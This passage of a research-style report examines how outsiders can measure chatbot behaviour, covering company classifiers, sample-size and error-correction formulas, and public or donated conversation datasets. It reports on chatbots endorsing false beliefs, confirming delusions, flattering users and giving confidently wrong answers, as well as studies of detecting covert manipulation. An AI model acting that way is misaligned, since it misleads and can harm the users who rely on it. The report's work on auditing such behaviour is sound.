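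Fixed categories also don't make the labels correct. To check that, someone has to read a sample of real conversations and compare them with the labels. The pilot's rules didn't allow this, though it was technically possible. For the 2024 paper, the company's staff read 200 conversations, half of which its safety systems had flagged. For a study of how chatbots can weaken people's control over their own beliefs and decisions, which covered 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025, the company calibrated its classifiers against human labels and reached more than 95 percent agreement. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compared a model's labels with Claude Code's logs, and the two agreed on code changes more than 90 percent of the time.

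Anthropic could run the same check for outside groups. Its staff could label a few hundred conversations using an outside group's questions, then publish how many true cases the model had caught and how many false ones it had added. Nobody outside the company would need to see a transcript. Anthropic restricts which employees may read conversations and for what purposes, so it would have to allow this use. Without such a check, an outside group can't tell whether a finding reflects Claude's behaviour or the way Claude labelled the conversations.

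### OpenAI's classifiers and clean room

OpenAI's 2025 paper on how people use ChatGPT used categories chosen in advance. Language models sorted messages from about 1.1 million sampled conversations by topic, by whether they concerned work, and by whether the user was asking for information, wanted something done, or was expressing something. No researcher read the messages. Fixed categories avoid unstable clusters and lurid names, but they can't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to list. Like Anthropic's partners, the researchers compared the models' labels with human ones on WildChat, so it is again uncertain whether a question that works there also works on conversations with the company's own users.

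Most of these labels describe the user's request. One comes closer to describing the chatbot's performance, because it records whether the user seemed satisfied, based on their next message. It would be a poor measure of sycophancy. People tend to be pleased when a chatbot agrees with them, so a version that endorsed more false beliefs could score better.

The paper's more original contribution is its use of a clean room, a closed computing environment where researchers can combine two sensitive datasets and take away only approved totals. OpenAI used one to match about 130,000 users to information about their education and occupation. The researchers could extract results only for groups of at least 100 users. They found, for example, that educated people in professional jobs were more likely to use ChatGPT for work.

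In Anthropic's pilot, partners could learn about users only from what Claude inferred from the text and from a few details such as country and language. A clean room could in principle also hold other information, such as answers to a loneliness questionnaire from users who had agreed to have them matched to their conversations, but it wouldn't make the labels on those conversations any more accurate.

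### Which claims such tools can test

These tools are best suited to testing claims about prevalence, provided that the questions have fixed answers and someone publishes an error check. The estimates are safest for common behaviours. Anthropic ran Insights on 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75 percent of US conversations touched on politics or social issues, and about 0.002 percent were requests that broke the company's election rules. Even if the whole sample was from the US, 0.002 percent would be only about five conversations. If the model wrongly flagged one in every 50,000 harmless conversations, all five could be errors, but the same error rate would barely change the figure for politics.

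Tamkin and colleagues write that the tool can't prove a behaviour absent, so it can't confirm a claim that a chatbot never does something. They also write that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. The example claim is easier to test if agreement with false beliefs is fairly common, but nobody has published a figure from Insights that would show whether it is.

How well these tools can test for differences between users depends on the information attached to the conversations. The Stanford group compared the 19 countries with at least 2,000 conversations each. Claude taught at similar rates in all of them, but users in countries that scored higher on an index of government readiness for AI more often tried to understand its output (a correlation of 0.54). This pattern across countries needn't hold across the people within them. Testing claims about teenagers, or about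 people with a history of psychosis, would require something like OpenAI's clean room, with better information about users than a model's guess from the text.

Changes between model versions are testable too. Anthropic drew METR's sample from a period spanning a Claude release so that METR could compare usage before and after it. METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and compared this with how long the task actually took. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time. Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, but estimates can correlate well with the true times even if every estimate is double the true time. Such an error would cancel out in a comparison between two models, unless people brought different tasks to the newer one. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings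 from coding agents* (2026), which tried a similar method on the organisation's own staff, checked the model's estimates against only 34 known completion times.

Comparisons over longer periods have a further weakness because the labelling model also changes. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to keep moving the tool to its latest models. If a newer Claude is better at spotting false beliefs, the chatbot will seem to endorse more of them each year. Labelling the old and new conversations with the same model would fix this, if the company still has the old ones.

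The tool can't currently follow the same users from one version to the next, because each study draws a fresh random sample. Anthropic counts this sampling as part of its privacy protection, and says it would have to reconsider that protection before supporting longitudinal research. So a rise in agreement after a release could come from a change in who uses Claude.

Summaries computed inside a company are least able to test causal claims. The Oxford group found that when Claude was warm, people tended to be more positive, and that when it refused or disagreed, people pushed back. Claude's warmth might make people more positive, or positive people might make Claude warmer. The pattern could also come from the labelling. Claude labelled both sides of each conversation, and if a friendly tone on one side affected its rating of the other, the ratings would be correlated even if neither side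 influenced the other. Running the same questions on another 250,000 conversations would reproduce the pattern without ruling out any of these explanations.

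## How many conversations a reliable rate needs

Each group in Anthropic's pilot got results from about 250,000 conversations. That is far more than a reliable estimate requires for a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in ten. But many of the behaviours people worry about most seem to be closer to one in a thousand. At that rate, even a large sample contains few cases, and a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time produces mostly false alarms.

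### Rare cases and large samples

Suppose that someone reads every conversation in a random sample and never makes a mistake. The rate in the sample will still differ a little from the true rate by luck. The number of conversations needed to keep that difference small is

n = z²(1 − p) / (r²p)

Here n is the number of conversations, p is the true rate, and r is the largest acceptable error as a fraction of p. The value of z depends on the confidence level. At 95 percent confidence, z is 1.96, and about 95 out of 100 such samples would give an estimate within the margin. At that level, measuring a true rate of 0.1 percent to within a fifth of its value (between 0.08 and 0.12 percent) takes about 96,000 conversations.

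A sample of that size would contain about 96 cases, and for rare behaviours precision depends mainly on the number of cases. Finding 96 cases of a behaviour ten times rarer would take about ten times as many conversations. The pilot's 250,000 conversations would contain about 250 cases of a one-in-a-thousand behaviour, enough to measure its rate to within an eighth of its true value.

A sample with no cases is also easy to misread. If a behaviour doesn't occur in n random conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A developer who tests 10,000 conversations and finds no failures has ruled out only rates above 0.03 percent. At that rate, a product with 100 million conversations a day would have 30,000 failures daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that behaviour unseen during development is likely to become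 prominent once a model is in wide use.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a shortcut for some questions. Its method uses a deliberately unsafe version of a model to estimate how likely the original is to produce rare harmful outputs. This requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. The method also can't measure how often real users write the kind of message that triggers the behaviour.

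### Many conversations from the same person

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. But a researcher who collects whole chat histories gets many conversations from each person, and people tend to return to the same subjects. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ (rho) is the correlation between conversations by the same user. This correlation is 0 if one conversation doesn't help predict the user's others, and 1 if all of a user's conversations turn out the same way.

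If each user supplies 20 conversations and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The number of conversations needed then rises from 96,000 to about 187,000, which requires roughly 9,400 users.

For a one-in-a-thousand behaviour, even a correlation of 0.05 between conversations by the same user means that if one conversation shows the behaviour, any other has about a 5 percent chance of showing it too, which is fifty times the average. The chance may well be higher for people experiencing a delusion. If it were 30 percent, the researcher would need about 640,000 conversations.

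However many conversations each user contributes, a sample is never equivalent to more independent conversations than the number of users divided by ρ. With ρ at 0.05, the 2,626 volunteers in one of the larger donation studies could supply the equivalent of at most about 52,500 independent conversations. Companies can largely avoid this limit by drawing conversations at random from all their users, so that most people contribute only one or two.

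### When a classifier does the counting

Researchers who need to check 96,000 conversations will use a language model to classify them if they can. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose the classifier has 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, and the true rate is again 0.1 percent.

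Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain the behaviour, and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900, which is 999 conversations. It flags 1,089 conversations in total, so the behaviour appears to occur in 1.09 percent of conversations, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1 percent. About 92 percent of the flagged conversations are false alarms.

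The same classifier works much better on common behaviours:

| True rate | Conversations needed to get within a fifth, with no labelling errors | Rate the classifier reports | Flagged conversations that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 860 | 9.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 1.89% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 1.09% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 960,000 | 1.01% | 99% |

The reported rates in the last two rows are almost the same, although one behaviour is ten times as common as the other. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of false alarms grows in proportion to the sample size.

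A specificity of 99 percent is also an optimistic assumption for a behaviour that is hard to define. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested classifiers and language-model judges on ten kinds of covert manipulation, including flattery that reinforces a user's beliefs. They made the test easy by having models express each behaviour openly in a single reply. The detectors still produced large numbers of false alarms or missed rare cases under conditions closer to real use, and more capable judges did not solve the problem. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that auditing rare behaviour needs "vanishingly small" false-positive rates.

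### Correcting the count

If the classifier's error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language models that grade other models' answers.

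But the correction can be badly wrong if the error rates that go into it are off by even a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose the true specificity is 99 percent. A researcher who believed it was 98.9 percent would get a corrected rate of −0.012 percent, which is impossible, and one who believed it was 99.1 percent would get 0.21 percent, about twice the true rate.

Measuring specificity that precisely takes a lot of hand-checking. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected rate that accounts for both sampling error and errors in estimating sensitivity and specificity. According to that formula, getting within a fifth of the true rate would take about 1.2 million hand-checked harmless conversations, even with an unlimited number of machine-labelled ones. Ignoring the classifier and reading 96,000 random conversations would achieve the same precision with less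 work.

Other corrections use hand labels more efficiently. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) favours prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form subtracts the average error found in a hand-labelled sample from the classifier's rate. The paper shows that this method gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula. For this example, though, its equations imply that even a tuned version would need about 89,000 randomly chosen hand labels, a reduction of only 7 percent, because a random sample contains too few true cases for the classifier to help much.

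Checking the conversations the classifier flagged makes more sense. About 1,100 of them would include roughly 90 true cases, enough to estimate the rate of caught cases (0.09 percent) to within a fifth. The true rate is at least this high, because the estimate leaves out cases the classifier missed. Finding those requires reading unflagged conversations too, and only about one in 10,000 of them would be a missed case. Even if someone read 10,000 and found none, missed cases could still add as much as 0.03 percentage points to the true rate.

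Outsiders therefore need human-checked samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, as well as counts. A few hundred labels on random conversations would be enough to study a common behaviour but would give almost no information about a rare one.

### Comparing two versions

Small changes between versions, which the example claim may involve, are much harder to detect than the behaviour itself. If a new version raised a rate from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, researchers would need about 430,000 conversations from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise (80 percent power), with a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If the rate doubled to 0.20 percent, they would need only about 23,500 from each. These figures again assume perfect labelling.

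Detecting the smaller rise with the classifier from the example would take about 5.4 million conversations per version, because false alarms obscure the difference. Even that many would be enough only if the classifier makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates on both versions.

A classifier's error rates may change between versions of a model. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 0.1 percent of conversations with both versions, but the new version has a warmer style and the classifier's specificity falls from 99 to 98.9 percent. A researcher who measured the error rates on the old version and used them for both would report that the behaviour had doubled.

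*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real models. Fiedler compared two models' answers to exam questions, using other language models as judges, and measured each judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1. This measure, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and only 0.09 on the second's. When Fiedler used the error rates measured on one model's answers to correct the results for both, one biology comparison favoured the worse model with high confidence.

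Lee and colleagues defend reusing a classifier's error rates when its accuracy depends only on whether something is a true case. Researchers can then add extra rare cases to the hand-labelled sample without biasing the Rogan–Gladen correction, though other methods can give wrong results. Fiedler's results suggest that researchers should not assume this condition holds across two versions of a chatbot without checking a sample from each.

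### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The shares of messages were 0.01 percent for psychosis or mania and 0.05 percent for suicide, though the suicide figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, the weekly percentages equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

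OpenAI calls these initial estimates and says they may change materially. In a footnote, it compares its system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. But it doesn't publish the system's sensitivity or specificity, or the number of conversations behind the estimates.

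The published rate limits how many false alarms there could have been. If the system flagged 0.07 percent of users, it can't have wrongly flagged more than that, so its specificity is at least about 99.93 percent. That is excellent by ordinary standards, but the true number of people could still fall anywhere in a wide range. If the specificity were 99.95 percent and the sensitivity 90 percent, the true number would be about 180,000. If there were no false alarms but the system caught only half the real cases, it would be 1.1 million.

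Asking more language models the same question wouldn't necessarily narrow the range, because they may share blind spots. According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), a language model's labels don't determine the true rate without some assumption about sensitivity or specificity, and even with one they give only upper and lower bounds.

Counting users is harder than counting messages because each message a person sends is another chance for a false flag. If a system checked each message separately and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would flag about 0.1 percent of the people who sent 100 harmless messages in a week. Heavy users would look more troubled because they write more. A classifier that checks each reply for agreement with false beliefs will likewise flag a larger share of long conversations than short ones, even if the chatbot never agrees with a false belief.

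OpenAI reports more checking of ChatGPT's replies than of its estimates of users in distress. Clinicians judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, but that agreement doesn't measure how accurately the system identifies people in distress. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 percent for the previous GPT-5 to 92 percent for the updated one. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad replies, so the results can show progress on hard cases but not how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

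OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October versions on further tests graded by language models. This is the kind of comparison Fiedler warns about, so readers need to know how accurately the graders scored each version. After the next release, the software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI had given "vanishingly little detail" about what these tests contained.

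### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Anthropic has published much more about its methods. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, take over their moral judgements, or make important personal decisions for them. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.

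About 1 in 1,300 of all the conversations (0.076 percent) showed severe potential for "reality distortion", which includes confirming a user's delusions or supplying made-up information. Anthropic puts the rate for mild cases at roughly 1 in 60. These are the closest published figures to the behaviour in the example claim. But they also cover other behaviour, such as unjustified certainty about what someone else is feeling, and they count conversations rather than false statements.

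The sample was large enough that a rate of 0.076 percent means about 1,140 conversations, so chance alone would put the rate off by only about 6 percent of its value. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had actually adopted a false belief, and found them in 0.048 percent of conversations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.052 percent. This interval accounts for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes.

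The evidence on those mistakes is thin. One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels, and Opus chose exactly the same level 74 percent of the time. Anthropic reports more than 95 percent agreement for this study, but that figure includes ratings that were one level off, so a "severe" that should have been "moderate" counts as agreement. The 50 conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs up or down, and the researchers deliberately over-represented severe cases. Such a sample is suitable for checking whether Opus recognises severe cases, but it can't reveal a false-alarm rate of a few in 10,000 ordinary conversations.

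Sharma and colleagues tested the first filter on 5,000 conversations with user feedback. The filter discarded about 12 percent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The researchers suggest that filtering may also reduce false alarms, but they did not formally evaluate this.

To detect signs of adopted false beliefs, the researchers adjusted the model's instructions until its answers matched their own on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have turned up many spurious cases while they searched for those examples. This is a good reason to doubt a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but it gives little reason to doubt a rate of 0.02 percent, which would account for about 40 percent of the reported cases. The researchers think their figure is probably too low, since people who act on bad advice rarely come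 back to say so. They may be right, but false alarms would raise the figure, and nobody has measured them. The researchers also warn against treating their rates as precise.

It also reports that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, based on more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback. With that many conversations, chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Anthropic can't say whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people started leaving feedback.

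Anthropic published its classification prompts, so outsiders can run them on public or donated conversations and label the same conversations by hand to find the model's errors. They can also use the prompts to study other chatbots. But only Anthropic's staff could check the labels on the conversations it sampled. By reading 200 of the roughly 1,140 conversations rated severe for reality distortion, they could estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, the share that deserved the rating.

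OpenAI could do the same for the users its system flags. Either company could then publish four numbers beside each rate: how many flagged cases its staff checked, how many of those were real, how many unflagged cases they checked, and how many of those the classifier had missed. To compare versions, it would need to publish a separate set for each.

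## What public and donated conversations can show

Outsiders who want to check labels themselves need conversations they can read. They have three ways to get them without the company's help. They can offer people a free chatbot in exchange for permission to publish the conversations, collect conversations people have already posted online, or ask people to hand over their chat histories.

### A free chatbot in exchange for the conversations

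WildChat, the collection Anthropic's partners used to test their questions, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes how the institute's researchers hosted two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models and data. Visitors agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations. The first large release holds about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from April 2023 to May 2024, according to Suh and Chang's *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026). A later release holds about 3.2 million, runs to July 2025 and adds newer models such as GPT-4o.

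WildChat's visitors used OpenAI's models through another organisation's web page, without ChatGPT's hidden instructions, memory or safety summaries. The dataset is therefore closer to a record of the API than of ChatGPT, although people often call these ChatGPT conversations.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected a million conversations in a similar way between April and August 2023 for *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Their site offered 25 models and published rankings of them to keep visitors interested. Nearly half the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Only 7,304 are with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2, so the collection provides little evidence about the products most people used even then.

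These sites attracted unusual visitors. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with the 2024 conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, programming accounted for 14.5 percent of WildChat conversations and 5.1 percent of Copilot's, and creative writing for 21.6 and 3.5 percent. Even WildChat's occasional users looked more like Copilot's heaviest users than its light ones. Programming is also less common on ChatGPT itself. A Harvard summary of OpenAI's 2025 usage paper puts it at 4.2 percent of messages, and Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, gives a recent figure of 4.6 percent.

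This need not contradict Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), which criticises public datasets for leaning towards casual use, because a collection is only skewed relative to some population. Many Copilot users in 2024 were looking up simple facts. Compared with them, a WildChat visitor writing a novel or a script is a power user, but the same visitor may well look casual compared with someone using Claude at work.

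Some WildChat "users" were probably programs. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of prompts with identical templates late in the collection period, for tasks such as translation. They dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid the worst spikes, which also removed most of the period covering the newest models.

### Conversations people chose to post

Most chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for these links and copied the conversations they found. Their collection, ShareChat, has 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025: 102,740 with ChatGPT, 17,305 with Perplexity, 14,415 with Grok, 7,402 with Gemini and 946 with Claude.

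Unlike WildChat, ShareChat contains conversations with the real products. Yan and colleagues also point out that people in WildChat knew researchers would read what they typed, which may have changed how they behaved, whereas people in ShareChat decided to share only afterwards. But by then they knew how the conversation had gone, and they may have shared it because the answer was brilliant or absurd. The archive must also have saved the page, which is less likely if someone sent the link privately to a friend. ShareChat therefore has a worse selection problem than WildChat, though its users' behaviour is less affected by being observed.

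Screenshots are even more selective, because the user picks the moment as well as the conversation. *AICompanionBench* (2026) extracted 43,851 snippets of conversation with Replika, a companion chatbot, from images that 7,074 people had posted on Reddit. A snippet can show that Replika said something alarming, but not what the user said in the hour before.

### Donated histories

In a typical donation study, participants request a copy of their data from the chatbot company and upload it to the researchers, who remove names and other direct identifiers. Some studies recruit through a company that already pays a panel of people for their data. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* obtained ChatGPT and Gemini histories covering July to October 2025 this way. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is much larger, with a panel of 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT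 conversations from July 2025 to June 2026.

Whole donated histories have an advantage over shared links because donors don't pick out the interesting conversations, so selection is mostly a matter of who donates. Researchers can also follow the donors over time, as *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) did. But people with something to hide can refuse, and donors can delete a chat before they export the rest. A person with a delusion about a chatbot seems unlikely to join a consumer panel and upload their chats. Others are put off by the effort of exporting a file, as Tech Policy Press noted of YouTube histories.

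All these records lack something that shaped the replies:

| Collection | Chatbots covered | What the record lacks | Who can read the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 mini and o1 | Everything ChatGPT adds to the model | Anyone |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 25 models from 2023, mostly open ones | Everything the commercial products add | Anyone |
| ShareChat | Five products, 72% ChatGPT | Hidden instructions, memory, the user's other chats; model version for Claude and Perplexity | Anyone |
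| Donated histories | Mostly ChatGPT, 2025–2026 | Hidden instructions, deleted chats, what the chatbot had remembered at the time | Usually only the research team |

A transcript may lack the context needed to interpret a reply. If ChatGPT tells a user that her business plan is "exactly right for someone like you", it may be flattering her, or it may be using something she told it in an earlier conversation. Even more context is missing with companion chatbots, since the donated transcripts in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) leave out the settings that users or platforms gave each character.

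### Pooling the collections

According to Guo, the seven datasets in the AI Observatory contain 24,521 conversations, with 85,633 exchanges between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. That range makes it useful for comparing what people do with different chatbots.

The pooled dataset is small for studying how chatbots behave. It averages under 500 conversations per model, so a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a thousand would turn up about 25 times in the whole pool and not at all for most models. Conversations average three and a half exchanges, so there can't be many long ones. Pooling seven groups of volunteers makes the result depend less on how any one group was recruited, but it doesn't produce a random sample.

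### What a study of behaviour on WildChat can establish

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often a chatbot fails without the user seeming to notice, using 100,000 English WildChat conversations. Three language models tagged each conversation for signals, such as a user expressing frustration or the chatbot acknowledging a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged from a summary of the tags whether the chatbot had failed and whether the user had given any sign of it.

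By this count, 63 percent of conversations contained a failure. Users gave no sign of a problem in 79 percent of those and a clear sign in 12 percent, and the rest were mixed. In one common type, the "confidence trap", the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. If these figures are even roughly right, a company that relies on complaints or on users' apparent satisfaction will miss most failures.

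The exact figure is less reliable. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94 percent of the failure labels when both used the same summaries, but on 86 percent when they worked from the transcripts alone, and both can be wrong even when they agree. The most common type of failure was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly. But users who got what they wanted also leave, and in 63 percent of the sample the user sent only one message. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share fell from 79 to 50 percent, which is still large.

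The models in these conversations are also old, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the messages from 2,000 single-message conversations. Failures became much rarer, and most of the remaining ones were still invisible. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that this rerun used the API instead of the products, and that people may ask for different things now. Part of the improvement may also come from the grading. They think Opus could label the original conversations reliably partly because it was far more capable than the models in them, but it didn't have that advantage when it graded its own answers.

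A rerun like this can't test the example claim. If a new model replaces the chatbot's second message, the user's third message no longer follows from it, and nobody knows what the user would have written. For long conversations, researchers have to use the original models' replies. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) found 15,881 English conversations in WildChat with at least seven turns, averaging about 30 messages. About 35 percent were with GPT-3.5, 35 percent with GPT-4o and 8.5 percent with GPT-4.1 mini. These conversations are enough to test whether those models agreed with false beliefs more often as conversations went on, provided the behaviour is fairly common. They can't show how GPT-5 or later models behave.

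### Differences between datasets and differences between chatbots

Comparing two collections of conversations is not enough to conclude that one chatbot behaves worse than another, as Biswas and Lin (2026) show in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. They counted how often users in ShareChat and WildChat followed a chatbot's answer with a message that asked for evidence or disputed the answer. When the chatbot had made a claim that could be checked, and the user engaged with it, this happened 30.3 percent of the time in ShareChat and 25.2 percent in WildChat.

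Biswas and Lin don't treat the gap between ShareChat and WildChat as a difference between chatbots, because the collections differ in too many ways at once. The chatbots in ShareChat might have given more dubious answers, but people might also be keen to share conversations in which they caught a chatbot making a mistake. The ShareChat conversations were about twice as long, and the two collections cover different models. Biswas and Lin kept only American users from WildChat, while the ShareChat users could be anywhere. The classifier might also have missed more disputes in one collection than in the other, which nobody has measured.

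The records also vary in what they preserve. In the same study, 31.9 percent of the chatbots' answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a written web address. Some of those answers may have had clickable sources on screen that are missing from the saved record.

Comparisons within a single collection can mislead in the same way. Yan and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector on ShareChat and found that Claude had the highest rate of toxic messages of the five services, at 6.4 percent. Claude's users also had the highest rate among users, at 5.6 percent, and services with more toxic users tended to have more toxic chatbots. It would be unwise to conclude from this that Claude is ruder than Grok, because ShareChat has only 946 Claude conversations, and a few people sharing long, unpleasant role-plays could produce the result.

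To isolate the effect of the users, Suh and Chang trained seven simulated users, each on a different collection of conversations, and had them all bring the same 100 maths problems to the same two open models. One of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, solved 9.6 percent of the problems with the user trained on WildChat and 26.8 percent with the one trained on ShareChat. With the WildChat user, the two models did about equally well. With a user trained on ShareGPT, an older collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, Qwen solved 24.8 percent and the other model 14.4 percent. Anyone comparing the two models would therefore have reached a different conclusion depending on which collection the simulated user was trained on.

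### Whether weighting can repair the selection

Pollsters who reach too many retired people give each of them less weight. The weight for a group is

weight = share of the population / share of the sample

Researchers can weight the conversations in a collection so that its mix of topics matches real use. If programming accounts for 15 percent of the collection and 5 percent of real use, each programming conversation gets a weight of one third. OpenAI publishes the shares of different topics on ChatGPT, so outsiders could already do something like this.

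But the collections differ in much more than topic. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to predict which collection a conversation came from, using only the user's messages, with giveaways such as redaction marks removed. It distinguished WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When they selected conversations so that both collections had the same mix of tasks, topics and kinds of follow-up, and the same average length, accuracy fell only to 74.9 percent. It fell by 3 and 6 points for the other two pairs they tested.

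Matching on topic and length therefore leaves most of the detectable difference in place, and outsiders can't tell whether the remaining difference matters. A weighted estimate of flattery, for example, could still be right, because the classifier may be picking up turns of phrase that have no effect on whether a chatbot flatters anyone.

The classifier itself offers a better way to weight. If *s* is the probability it assigns to a conversation coming from the target population, and it was trained on equal numbers from each side, the weight is

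weight = s / (1 − s)

A conversation that looks three times as typical of the target as of the collection gets a weight of three. Suh and Chang used these weights to choose training data for their simulated users, which improved the fit to all seven target collections. But weighting WildChat towards ChatGPT would require training the classifier on a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, which only OpenAI has. OpenAI could train the classifier internally and publish a weight for each WildChat conversation without releasing its users' messages. The weights would need a privacy check because they would depend on private data.

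Weighting also makes estimates less precise. The effective sample size is roughly (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each conversation and the sums cover all conversations. Suppose long conversations are 30 percent of real use but only 100 of the 10,000 conversations in a collection. Each long one then gets a weight of 30 and each short one about 0.7, so the effective sample size is only about 1,050.

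Weighting by topic, length or age can't correct for people choosing conversations because of the behaviour itself. Suppose a chatbot endorsed a false belief in 100 of 1,000 conversations about relationships. If people are embarrassed by those 100 and donate only 40 percent of them, but 80 percent of the rest, researchers will see 40 cases in 760 conversations and report a rate of 5.3 percent instead of 10. Giving relationship conversations more weight doesn't help, because the missing ones differ from the donated ones. With shared links, the estimate could easily be too high instead.

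### The case for imperfect data that anyone can read

People who use these collections mostly know this. *AI Fiction in the Wild* concedes that WildChat is unrepresentative and that nobody knows its users' demographics, but calls it "likely the best public dataset that exists". A biased sample that anyone can read has some advantage over a better sample that nobody outside the company can check.

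Someone who doubts that 79 percent of failures are invisible can download the conversations and labels and read a few hundred. They can also change the definition of failure and rerun the analysis. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its figures on reality distortion this way. Partly for this reason, Hicke and Tomlinson included WildChat in their study. Microsoft couldn't release the Copilot conversations, but Hicke and Tomlinson could publish their code and labels for WildChat.

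Their comparison also shows that some findings carry over from one group of users to another and others don't. In both datasets, individual people changed their habits very little over time, and another team working on WildChat had reached a similar conclusion. But Copilot users narrowed the range of things they did by 10 to 30 percent as they gained experience, while most WildChat users tried more kinds of task. Nobody could have told from WildChat alone which finding would carry over.

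Researchers could run the same test on several collections with different recruitment methods. If WildChat, ShareChat and donated histories all show the chatbot agreeing with false beliefs more often late in a conversation, one recruitment method is unlikely to explain the pattern. If the results conflict, researchers will know not to generalise from any one collection. Consistent results are weaker evidence about people missing from every collection, who may include people in a serious crisis.

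Donated histories are the most promising of these collections for recent products, but most are not open to everyone. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* restricts access to the research team, and Rutgers University publishes only totals. This caution is reasonable, because a long history can reveal private facts that the donor never meant to share. But readers then have to trust the academics' labels much as they would a company's. Donation projects could reduce this problem by letting a second team check a sample of the labels under the same confidentiality rules.

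## Whether conversation records can be made anonymous and stay useful

If someone could remove the privacy risk from chat histories while keeping them usable, donation projects could open their collections and companies could share record-level data. To test the example claim, researchers would also need each user's records to stay linked.

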